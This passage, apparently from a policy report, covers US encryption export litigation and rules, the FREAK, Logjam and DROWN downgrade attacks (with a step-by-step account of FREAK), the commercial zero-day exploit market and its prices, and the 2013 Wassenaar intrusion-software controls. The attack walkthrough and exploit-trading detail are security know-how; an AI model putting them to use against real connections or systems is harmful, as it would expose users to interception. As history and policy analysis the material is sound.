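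A district judge ruled for Bernstein three times, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the last of these rulings by two votes to one. Its decision, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer without conveying anything to a person. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that people can read source code as it is, but a computer can't use it until another program translates it. She added that if being useful to a machine removed constitutional protection, ordinary speech would lose it as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands.

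Because the judges accepted source code as speech, they treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, which this system lacked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but that limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the president. No court could review a refusal. The judges expressed no view on whether object code was speech, but they found the rules on source code too entangled with the other encryption rules to strike down separately.

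Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He wrote that most people use encryption source code to protect their communications rather than to express anything, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. The third judge voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and thought the case was suitable for the Supreme Court. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) warned companies to keep applying for licences.

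The warning was sensible, because the ruling lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing in June, and on 30 September 1999 the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) also withdrew the opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, so the appeals ruling never became settled law, although people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech. The larger panel never heard the case. After the export rules changed in January 2000, the court sent it back to the original three judges, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could put his code online. A district judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against him.

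The appeals ruling that survived came from Ohio and was narrower. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. A district judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that source code was "inherently functional".

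The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate, just as musicians use scores that few members of the public can read. They added that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. They didn't decide whether the encryption controls passed this test. The rules had changed by then, so they sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new ones.

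Karn's case also returned to the district court in 1997, when the appeals court in Washington sent it back undecided because control over encryption had moved to the Commerce Department. The district court later ordered a hearing on whether a disk really made it easier to produce a working program than the printed page did, a narrow question that officials had never answered convincingly.

So no appeals court left a binding decision on whether the licensing of encryption source code was constitutional. *Junger* established that source code counts as speech in Ohio and three nearby states. The government must therefore justify restricting it there, but the ruling did not create a right to export it.

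### What the January 2000 rule changed

On 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer decide whether a company could export encryption. Schneier (1999) wrote in *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the administration had a long record of promising export relief and not delivering it. This time the Commerce Department did issue the rule, on 14 January 2000, after revising a draft that companies and privacy groups had criticised.

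Under the rule, the restrictions on a product depended on how companies sold it and who bought it. Companies could export "retail" products with keys of any length to any customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria). A retail product had to sell widely and in large volumes, or be freely available. It could not be customised for each user, need extensive support after the sale, or be designed to protect communications infrastructure. Companies could sell other products to private customers, but usually needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments.

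A company still had to submit a new product for a one-time technical review. If it heard nothing within thirty days, it could start shipping, whereas before it had to wait for a licence. The government could ask for more time, on grounds that Diffie and Landau considered vague. Companies also had to report exports of products with keys longer than 64 bits, except exports to American firms abroad.

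Programmers who made source code freely available, without charging royalties, could now post it on the internet if they told the Commerce Department when they did so. This gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had asked for. Diffie and Landau thought even the notice requirement might be unconstitutional. They also thought it rather pointless, since the intelligence agencies it served presumably monitored the web anyway.

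They admired the rest of the rule more, calling it a clever compromise. It made the products that individuals and small companies used fairly easy to export, but not equipment for protecting national telephone networks, which were the main target of American interception. The government was now trying to separate military from civilian encryption by looking at the customer instead of the encryption's strength.

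In June 2000 the European Union decided to let companies export encryption freely to other member states and close trading partners, including the United States. The Clinton administration responded in July by relaxing its own rules again, offering American companies similar freedom to sell to the same countries, including their governments. They still had to submit products for review but could ship them straight away.

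Parts of this system are still in force in 2026. Encryption remains on the control list, and most exporters rely on a licence exception that descends from the 2000 rule. Since 2010 companies have been able to classify most ordinary products themselves, without waiting for a government review, so the controls now mostly mean paperwork for someone writing an ordinary app. Some products, such as powerful network equipment and tools for breaking encryption, still need a review, and their makers have to report sales twice a year. Exporters need a licence to sell the most sensitive products to many foreign governments, and to export to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the notice requirement for open-source code that uses standard encryption, but kept it for code with unpublished or home-made ciphers.

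### Why the government gave way

Industry had estimated the cost of the old controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that they would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The wide range suggests the estimate was shaky, and much of the total came from slower growth and lost savings elsewhere in the economy rather than lost encryption sales. The evidence on foreign competition also had a sponsor with a stake in the issue. Schneier notes that Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying coalition, released the George Washington University survey of foreign encryption products. The survey found more than 800 products but could confirm strong encryption in only 167.

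Even without precise figures, companies could persuade politicians. More than 100 companies and organisations had joined the coalition, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, and online shopping was giving the public a reason to want encryption too. Gore was also running for president, and Diffie and Landau point out that the old policy was unpopular in Silicon Valley, whose support he needed.

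Pressure from Congress probably explains the timing. By 1999, a bill to free most encryption exports, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a comfortable majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto. Five committees had approved the bill, but two had rewritten it to keep strict controls, so its supporters couldn't be certain which version would reach a vote. The administration announced its own change before any vote. This gave industry most of what it wanted while leaving officials free to tighten the rules later, which a new law would have prevented.

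The influence of the court cases is harder to assess. The Ninth Circuit's decision was still standing when Gore made his announcement, and if the Supreme Court had agreed with it, the government could have lost its power to license source code altogether. Changing the rules avoided that risk. The exemption for free source code, which was missing from the earlier draft, is the part of the final rule most likely to have been influenced by the lawsuits. But it also had a practical cause. Programmers around the world were now writing open-source software together, so there was no single manufacturer for the government to regulate. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

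Foreign governments had a less direct influence. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which should have reduced the advantage of foreign sellers. Then a report to the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were using it for commercial spying, and European governments lost interest in helping keep encryption weak. This explains the second relaxation, in July 2000, better than the first.

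The Pentagon had its own reason to want a change, because it was trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and the controls kept strong encryption out of much of it.

The intelligence agencies may also have cared less about the controls by then. Diffie and Landau argue that as the government increasingly justified its policy by citing terrorists and drug dealers, its proposals came to suit the police, who wanted to read particular messages under a court order. The proposals were less useful for the NSA's bulk interception, and the agency defended them less vigorously.

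The government had other ways to get at encrypted messages. Along with its new policy, the administration proposed a law that would have given an FBI technical centre $80 million over four years to help police deal with encryption. It would also have let prosecutors hide from a court how they had decrypted a message. No member of Congress introduced it. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products to make them easier to exploit. The documents show that losing the export controls didn't stop the NSA from reading encrypted messages. But they date from long after the rule changed, so they can't prove that the agency gave way in 1999 because it had a substitute ready.

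### The weak encryption that stayed in place

The January 2000 rule made export-grade encryption unnecessary, but many web servers went on accepting it for another fifteen years in case a very old browser needed it. Browsers and servers protect their connections with a system called SSL, or TLS in its later versions, and agree on which ciphers to use at the start of each connection. In the 1990s, programmers included deliberately weak options so that American software could connect to the versions sold abroad.

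The weak options often used 512-bit RSA public keys. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers because an attacker can factor an RSA key, finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it, far more quickly than they could try every possibility. In 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit number in seven months using about 300 computers. Schneier estimated that this took a fiftieth of the effort needed to break DES. By 2015, anyone could do it in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power.

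In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK, which tricked modern browsers into using these old keys. It worked as follows:

1. Someone visits a bank's website over a café's wireless network. The browser sends a list of the strong ciphers it is willing to use.
2. An attacker who controls the network intercepts the list and replaces it with a request for export-grade RSA.
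3. The bank's server still supports this, so it sends back a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
4. The browser never asked for a weak key and should reject it. Because of a programming error, it accepts the key and uses it to encrypt the secret from which both sides will calculate the keys for the connection.
5. The attacker, who has already found the two prime factors of the weak key, decrypts that secret. The attacker can then forge the final messages that are supposed to reveal tampering, and read or change everything that follows.

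Attackers had enough time because many servers created one weak key at startup and reused it until the next restart. An attacker could request the key, break it overnight, and intercept customers' connections the next day.

A University of Michigan scan found that 36.7% of web servers with certificates trusted by browsers were vulnerable when researchers announced FREAK. Among all servers offering encrypted web connections, the share was 26.3%. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable. A visitor to one of these servers was at risk only if their browser had the error and an attacker could intercept the connection. But Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones had the error, so very many people were still exposed.

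Two months later, another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the design of TLS itself, so even a browser that followed the protocol correctly could be fooled. About 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of these servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a single week of calculation, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

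The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, affected about a third of all servers offering encrypted web connections. It used SSLv2, a version from 1995 that browsers had long abandoned but many servers still accepted. An attacker recorded ordinary modern connections, then sent the server thousands of specially made SSLv2 messages and used its replies, which relied on 40-bit export encryption, to work out the key to one of the recordings. This took less than eight hours and cost about $440 in rented computing. Updating the browser didn't help. Even a web server that refused SSLv2 could be vulnerable if the same organisation used its key on an old mail server that allowed it.

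The export rules were only partly to blame. SSLv2 had other serious flaws, FREAK depended on a mistake in browsers, and server operators had been free to switch off the weak options since 2000. But they had little reason to look for them, because the options did no visible harm and removing one might cut off a customer. American officials had designed the limit to keep foreigners' messages readable for a few years, but it later exposed American banks and government offices to any attacker with $100 and access to the same network.

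## The trade in undisclosed software flaws, 2002 to 2017

Strong encryption protects a message as it travels between two devices, but anyone who breaks into either device can read it. As encryption spread, intelligence agencies and police relied more on such break-ins, which usually require a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed. By the early 2000s, researchers who found these flaws could sell them legally. The trade grew for more than a decade with very few rules, and governments were its biggest customers.

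### The first buyers

Hackers had long swapped exploits among themselves, mostly for prestige. Researchers who wanted to stay respectable reported flaws to the software's maker and received a brief acknowledgement when the patch came out. Few makers paid for these reports, though Netscape had offered $1,000 for bugs in 1995, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was paying $500 a decade later.

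Security companies paid more. iDefense began buying flaws from outside researchers in 2002, and TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, followed in 2005 with its Zero Day Initiative. Both reported the flaws to the software makers. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) reports that the Zero Day Initiative had 532 registered researchers and bought 82 flaws in 2006. The two programmes typically paid $2,000 to $10,000 per flaw, although Miller said in a talk that iDefense was offering $16,000 to $24,000 for flaws in some widely used server programs.

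Charlie Miller had worked for the NSA for five years, and his paper describes his own attempts to sell flaws. In the summer of 2005 he found one in a common Linux server program that let an attacker break in over a network. He spent more than eight months getting the NSA's permission to release it. A friend with government contacts then offered it to buyers for a 10% commission. One agency bid $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked too little.

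The second agency wanted the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux. It didn't yet, so Miller handed over his code for testing. Two weeks later he still had no decision. He posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list, hidden in a bogus message. The hash revealed nothing about the code but would let him prove he'd had it first. He finally accepted $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and got a cheque in the mail.

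His next attempt failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint and asked for help selling it. Miller guessed that it was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company, but he had no reliable prices to go on and didn't know whom to call. He had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a foreign security company when he learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, which had lasted 24 days.

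### Proving that an exploit works

Miller's difficulties came largely from selling information, since a buyer who has seen a flaw no longer needs to pay for it. A demonstration on the seller's computer proves little, because the seller may have tampered with it. If the demonstration takes place on the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the attack and copy it. Even a description can reveal too much, because a seller who names the version in which a flaw first appeared has told the buyer which changes to search.

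Miller suggested meeting in person. The buyer would bring the operating system and the target program on disc and install them on the seller's hardware while the seller watched. The seller would then attack that machine over a cable and take the hardware home. This would be slow and expensive, and a seller with doctored hardware could still cheat.

Buyers pay most for exclusive rights, but a seller still knows the flaw after the sale and could sell it again. A contract can require him to return the money if he reveals the flaw, but the buyer would struggle to prove that he had resold it under another name. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought flaws, told a reporter, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

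Exploit brokers made a business of solving these problems. A broker buys zero-days from researchers, or sells on their behalf, mostly to governments. It knows the buyers, and it has a reputation to lose if it cheats either side. Adriel Desautels, an early American broker who later ran Netragard, told Miller that his group received about five submissions a day and completed one or two deals a month. VUPEN, a French company, both wrote and bought exploits, and its chief executive later founded another broker, Zerodium. Large defence contractors such as Raytheon and Northrop Grumman also joined the trade.

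Schneier argued in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that this growth hurt everyone else. When fame was the main reward for finding a flaw, researchers had a reason to publish, and software makers fixed what they published, but selling to a government gives researchers a reason to keep quiet. Software makers could in theory have paid researchers more to disclose flaws, but the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian told a 2012 conference that they would never win a bidding war with the NSA (Cluley, 2012, *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt*).

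### Prices and terms in the Hacking Team emails

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to governments and bought exploits to get it onto people's devices. In July 2015 an intruder leaked the company's email archive, which gave outsiders one of their first looks at actual exploit sales. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, examined the correspondence with each supplier. Much of it resembles ordinary technology purchasing, with catalogues, test periods and arguments over specifications.

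Hacking Team's best supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. In October 2013 he charged the company $45,000 for an exploit for Flash, an Adobe add-on that browsers then used for video and animation. The company had three days to test the exploit and offered to fly Toropov to Milan to watch, but he trusted it to run the tests without him. It then paid him $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 in successive months, on condition that Adobe didn't patch the flaw in the meantime.

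These instalments work as a warranty. The buyer can't tell how long a flaw will last, and a dishonest seller could sell one he knew was about to become public. Spreading the payments makes the seller share the loss. In April 2015 Hacking Team bought another Flash exploit from Toropov for $39,000, and when it was patched within a month, he supplied a free replacement. Netragard's contract had a similar schedule for anything above $40,000, with half the price paid first and the rest in two equal payments.

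Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, so he probably often resold the exploits he sold without them. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for shared use. Hacking Team negotiated for so long that someone else bought the exploit.

The specification mattered as much as the price. In 2014 Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit from Netragard for $80,500, down from $100,000. Its testers found that the exploit failed on a newer version of Windows, but Netragard replied that the specification had never included it. The developer offered to add support for that version for $30,000. Hacking Team also appears to have bought a Microsoft Office exploit that was fake.

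Finding a flaw did not guarantee a usable exploit. Hacking Team paid an Italian researcher €3,500 a month to run fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to other software until it crashes. In October 2013 he found a promising crash in Firefox. The company tried for months to turn it into an exploit without success, and VUPEN then won a hacking contest with the same bug.

Hacking Team was a second-rate customer, so the prices it paid are a poor guide to the top of the market. Many sellers dealt only with governments. VUPEN told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and weren't worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. Desautels said an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million.

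### List prices and sale prices

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, estimated what an exploit costs to make. It assumed a developer on $150,000 a year plus overheads, who took 30 days to find a flaw and 22 days to write the exploit. The labour came to about $30,000, excluding searches that found nothing. Governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits and up to $300,000 for some, so much of the price was for scarcity.

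Published price lists usually state the most that a broker might pay for an ideal product, and sellers told Ablon and Bogart that people in the trade routinely exaggerated prices to anyone who might publish them. But listed prices can also be too low. One research firm said it charged three to five times what Zerodium advertised.

The largest figures are for chains. A modern phone runs each app in a sandbox, an enclosed area with few powers, so an attacker may need one exploit to get into the app, another to get out of the sandbox and a third to control the phone. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

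| Year | Target | Price | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Linux server program | $50,000 | Sale |
| 2007 | PowerPoint | $12,000 | Agreed, then lost to a patch |
| 2013 | Flash | $45,000, non-exclusive | Sale |
| 2014 | Flash, with sandbox escape | $215,000, exclusive | Netragard's catalogue |
| 2014 | Adobe Reader | $80,500 | Sale |
| 2024 | Chrome | Up to $3 million | Crowdfense's public offer |
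| 2024 | Android | Up to $5 million | Crowdfense's public offer |
| 2024 | iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense's public offer |

Prices have probably risen a great deal, because Apple, Google and others have made their products much harder to attack. But the table exaggerates the rise by comparing sales of single exploits with offers for whole chains.

### How long a flaw stays secret

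A zero-day loses most of its value when somebody else finds it and tells the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart had unusually good data on how often this happens, because a group they call BUSBY gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* reported that BUSBY had supplied exploits to governments and that many of its members had worked for governments.

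Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart could not simply average their lifetimes. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. They fitted a curve to the 127 exploits with usable dates, assuming the same risk of exposure at every age. The chance that a flaw is still secret after *t* years is then e^(−0.145*t*), and the average life is 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

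They also asked what share of a collection an owner would lose each year by regularly discarding flaws that had become public, and found a median of about 5.7%. The share was less than 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. People arguing about rediscovery had often quoted a percentage without giving a period, which makes almost any figure possible.

A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) published a higher estimate from Harvard in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a free encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two cases among 57 flaws, but its records missed even Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two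 groups found within days of each other.

These are the corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that the first version, in July 2017, gave 15% to 20% for the three larger products. That version relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but Google's testing system had generated some of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from one person. The July abstract also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, a calculation the revised paper dropped.

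The two studies' results differ partly because they examined different flaws. BUSBY wanted flaws that would stay secret, and its researchers often searched deep in the code by hand. The Harvard data came from public reporting programmes, where many people look in the same places with similar tools. The Harvard method could also miss rediscoveries, because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. For that reason, its figure of 12.7% is probably too low.

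RAND's 5.7% also understates the risk that outsiders would expose a new flaw, because it is a share of the whole collection, including flaws that had already survived for years and flaws in abandoned products that no one would ever patch. Ablon and Bogart's survival table shows that outsiders exposed 26 of the 127 dated flaws, about a fifth, within a year of discovery. The gap between the studies therefore largely disappears for newly found flaws.

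Neither study measured how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this criticism of RAND's work, and it applies equally to Harvard's. Overlap would be more likely if intelligence services search for similar flaws in similar ways, but less likely if each stops looking once it has a few good ways into a product.

### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

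The rediscovery rate matters because a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to it. Secrecy does them no harm if nobody else ever finds the flaw, but if a criminal finds it a month later, the agency has had a month's use of it while the public went without a warning. An agency holding 100 flaws for a year would expect others to find about six of them at RAND's rate and 13 at Harvard's, without knowing which. Herr argued, in remarks published by CyberScoop, that the higher rate meant governments should keep fewer flaws or review them more aggressively.

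A low rate of rediscovery doesn't settle the matter either. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that different people may seldom find the same flaw because there are so many. Patching one would then give users little protection, since an attacker could find another. But one rediscovered flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than dozens in obscure programs, so an average rate can hide most of the risk.

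Governments can also lose flaws to thieves. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA exploits, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used one of them to spread around the world. Microsoft had issued a patch before the attacks, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that the attacks drew attention to the danger of leaving flaws unpatched so that the government can use them.

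The American government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" is official jargon for competing interests). Officials from intelligence, police and civilian agencies compare the flaw's usefulness with the harm it could do if someone else used it. The White House published the rules in November 2017. One weakness is that the government may have promised a seller not to reveal the flaw. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a locked iPhone, then said it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

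A government that wants to regulate this market has to restrict its own suppliers. If it makes sellers report flaws to software makers, the exploits it buys will stop working once those flaws are fixed. If it restricts exports, it may drive researchers to brokers abroad. The United States reportedly spent $25 million on exploits in 2013, and a later RAND study estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. Italy, whose police and intelligence services also used such tools, gave Hacking Team broad permission to export.

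Governments also have influence as the main customers. Ablon and Bogart suggested that a government could hold prices down by coordinating its purchases. It could presumably also refuse to buy from brokers that supply repressive states, although checking whom a broker supplies would be difficult. Netragard claimed to sell only to American buyers, but it knowingly supplied Hacking Team through an American intermediary, and by March 2015 it was dealing with Hacking Team directly.

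### What AI has changed so far

By 2026, AI models were finding more flaws than any broker had handled. Mozilla credited Anthropic's model Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed in a single Firefox release. Pesoli and colleagues warn against assuming that each of these bugs could have been sold. Brokers pay for a reliable, secret way into a particular product, and most bug reports describe a weakness that may not provide one.

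They also distinguish the cost of suspecting a flaw from the cost of confirming one. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $2 each, an engineer spends an hour worth $100 checking each one, and 50 are real. Each confirmed flaw costs $2,040. Making the model free would reduce that only to $2,000. Larger savings come when AI also does the checking, writes the demonstration and drafts the patch. Pesoli and colleagues describe systems that increasingly do these things.

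Spending has changed most clearly on the defenders' side. Google paid researchers more than $17 million for reported flaws in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and later adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards for the AI era. Evidence on brokers' prices is thinner. Crowdfense made its 2024 offers before the strongest AI models were available. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 article by a company that sells AI security tools, puts an iPhone exploit chain at up to $9 million and argues that brokers pay more as better tools leave fewer easily found flaws. The argument is plausible, but the $9 million figure is another asking price.

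AI could raise or lower the price of exploits. It makes them cheaper to produce, which should increase supply. It also helps defenders find the same flaws sooner, so an exploit may earn money for less time. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, expects that both sides will have to move faster. A buyer might pay less for an exploit likely to last six months, or much more for one of the few that still last for years.

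Rediscovery should rise if many people search the same code with the same few models. Herr and colleagues had already argued that fuzzers would lead different people to the same flaws because anyone can use them. RAND's average life of 6.9 years comes from a time when skilled people did most of the searching, so it is probably too long for software that AI models now examine routinely. It may still be about right for old industrial equipment that nobody patches, even if the models find many flaws in it.

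## The 2013 agreement to control intrusion software

After several governments fell in the Arab uprisings of 2011, files from their archives revealed which North American and European companies had been supplying them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, such companies had sold surveillance technology to security agencies in countries including Bahrain and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment that activists said had enabled the torture of Libyan dissidents, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Maurer and Morgus, in *Exporting Surveillance*, put the trade in surveillance technology at about $5 billion a year by 2011.

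Existing export rules missed some of these products, and Britain and France drew particular criticism for letting companies sell them to authoritarian governments. In response, Britain proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement control "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", meaning programs that secretly take control of a device, and France proposed that it control equipment that monitors the traffic of a whole network. The members approved both proposals in Vienna in December 2013, as Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* reported. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists them as new on 4 December.

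The Carnegie Endowment considers this the first time the Arrangement took on a human rights purpose, but the entries don't mention human rights or the customer. The negotiators needed a technical feature that distinguished spyware from other software, and the vendors' advertising suggested one. Hacking Team claimed in its brochures that its product got past antivirus programs and personal firewalls, and FinFisher, a rival product from the British-German company Gamma, supposedly bypassed 40 antivirus systems. The British definition starts from this ability to get past a device's defences.

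### The definition and the entries

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which carries the 2013 wording, sets two conditions for intrusion software. A program must meet both:

1. Its authors specially designed or modified it either to stay hidden from "monitoring tools" or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". The device can be a computer or anything else that is able to connect to a network.
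2. It extracts data, changes data, or alters "the standard execution path" of another program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures include sandboxing and two techniques built into modern operating systems. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) stops a computer from running instructions in parts of memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. The list doesn't define "standard execution path", which presumably means the order in which a program normally carries out its instructions.

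The negotiators explicitly excluded hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine), debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that owners or manufacturers install to track lost devices.

No entry requires a licence for intrusion software itself. The three new entries cover things that work with it or help someone to make it:

- **4.A.5:** systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
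- **4.D.4:** software specially designed or modified for any of those four purposes.
- **4.E.1.c:** technology for the development of intrusion software.

"Technology" here means information, including diagrams, manuals, training, consulting and working knowledge. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. Two older entries also control software for developing or producing the products in 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, and technology for developing, producing or using them.

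General exemptions apply to all these controls. Software needs no licence if it is already public, or if shops or websites sell it to anyone and buyers can install it without much help. Technology is exempt if it is already public or counts as basic scientific research.

The French entry, 5.A.1.j, is much narrower. It covers a surveillance system only if the system analyses application-level traffic on a carrier-class network, such as a country's main internet backbone, extracts message content and metadata, and indexes the results. The system must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or email address, and to map the relationships of a person or group. The entry does not cover a system that does everything except the mapping, or one designed for marketing. Privacy International feared that this entry would miss some of the most worrying products, while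 the British one would catch more than intended.

### What the drafters meant to spare

The odd structure of the British entries was deliberate. Officials who had helped draft them told Privacy International that they wanted to control the software that creates, delivers and instructs malware, but not the malware that infects a device. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly exchange malware samples, and a licence requirement would have slowed them down.

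In an explanation that Privacy International published in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the officials also said that zero-day exploits would need no licence, because the entries didn't cover a program merely for being useful to an attacker. Vulnerability reports wouldn't need a licence either, and neither would the software people use to jailbreak an iPhone, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions. Negotiators gave Just Security a similar account and named FinFisher as an example of what they did want to control. A commercial surveillance system of that kind takes a good deal of labour and supporting software to run, so they hoped to control the trade at that point.

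This was a reasonable idea, because a government that buys spyware needs a way to prepare it for each target, get it onto a phone and collect what it sends back. If the vendor can't export the tools for this, the spyware is not much use to a police force without programmers. Privacy International also thought it unlikely that the British government had ignored the effect on legitimate companies, since the government was spending £860 million over five years to promote the country's cyber security industry. But the organisation expressed doubts about products for penetration testing, and it pointed out that most countries had no definition of "specially designed".

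### Five items under the 2013 text

The table applies the original wording to five items, assuming a country that has copied it into national law without changes.

| Item | Is it intrusion software? | Would exporting it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploit | Usually | Usually not for the file, but often for a private explanation |
| Spyware vendor's command server | No, it controls intrusion software | Yes |
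| Commercial penetration-testing framework | Parts of it are | Yes, unless anyone can buy it at retail |
| Tool that writes exploits automatically | No, it produces intrusion software | Yes, unless it is public or on open sale |
| Program that patches running software | Arguably | Arguably |

A **proof-of-concept exploit** can meet both conditions even if it is harmless, like the picture file in the earlier example that makes a mail server open its calculator. On a modern server, DEP would block instructions hidden in picture data from running, and ASLR would hide the addresses the exploit needs. A working exploit has to get round such protections, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second by making the mail program run instructions from outside. On an old server without these protections, the same kind of file might not qualify, because it would have no protections to get round.

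The researcher can still send the file abroad, because no entry covers intrusion software itself. But an exploit meant to install spyware delivers a second piece of intrusion software, and 4.D.4 covers software for delivering it. The drafters' assurance about zero-days is therefore more reliable for a demonstration than for an exploit built into an attack. Phone jailbreaks raise the same difficulty, since they often combine exploits with the code that delivers them. American officials were still answering a question about this in BIS (2022), a set of answers for exporters.

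The researcher's explanation is a bigger problem than her file. 4.E.1.c covers information that someone would need to develop an exploit, and a private email describing how she defeated ASLR and took control of the program contains such information. Under the original wording, it makes no difference that she wants to get the flaw fixed. She needs no licence to publish the same explanation.

Britain's export officials read the entry in much this way. Their 2015 guidance treated research as controlled if it explained how to defeat countermeasures and run instructions supplied from outside the program, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. The officials suggested that a description would probably be exempt if the only result was to open a calculator. Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security start-up, correctly objected that opening a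 calculator also means running outside instructions. The calculator test was more lenient than the entry but had no basis in its text, and a competent reader could replace the calculator with something harmful.

The entries were meant for cases like a spyware vendor's command server, and they cover it well. The program on the victim's phone hides from security software and copies messages, so it is intrusion software and needs no licence by itself. The server that sends it orders and receives the messages falls under 4.A.5 as a system for operating and communicating with intrusion software. The control software falls under 4.D.4, as does the program that builds a new copy of the spyware for each target.

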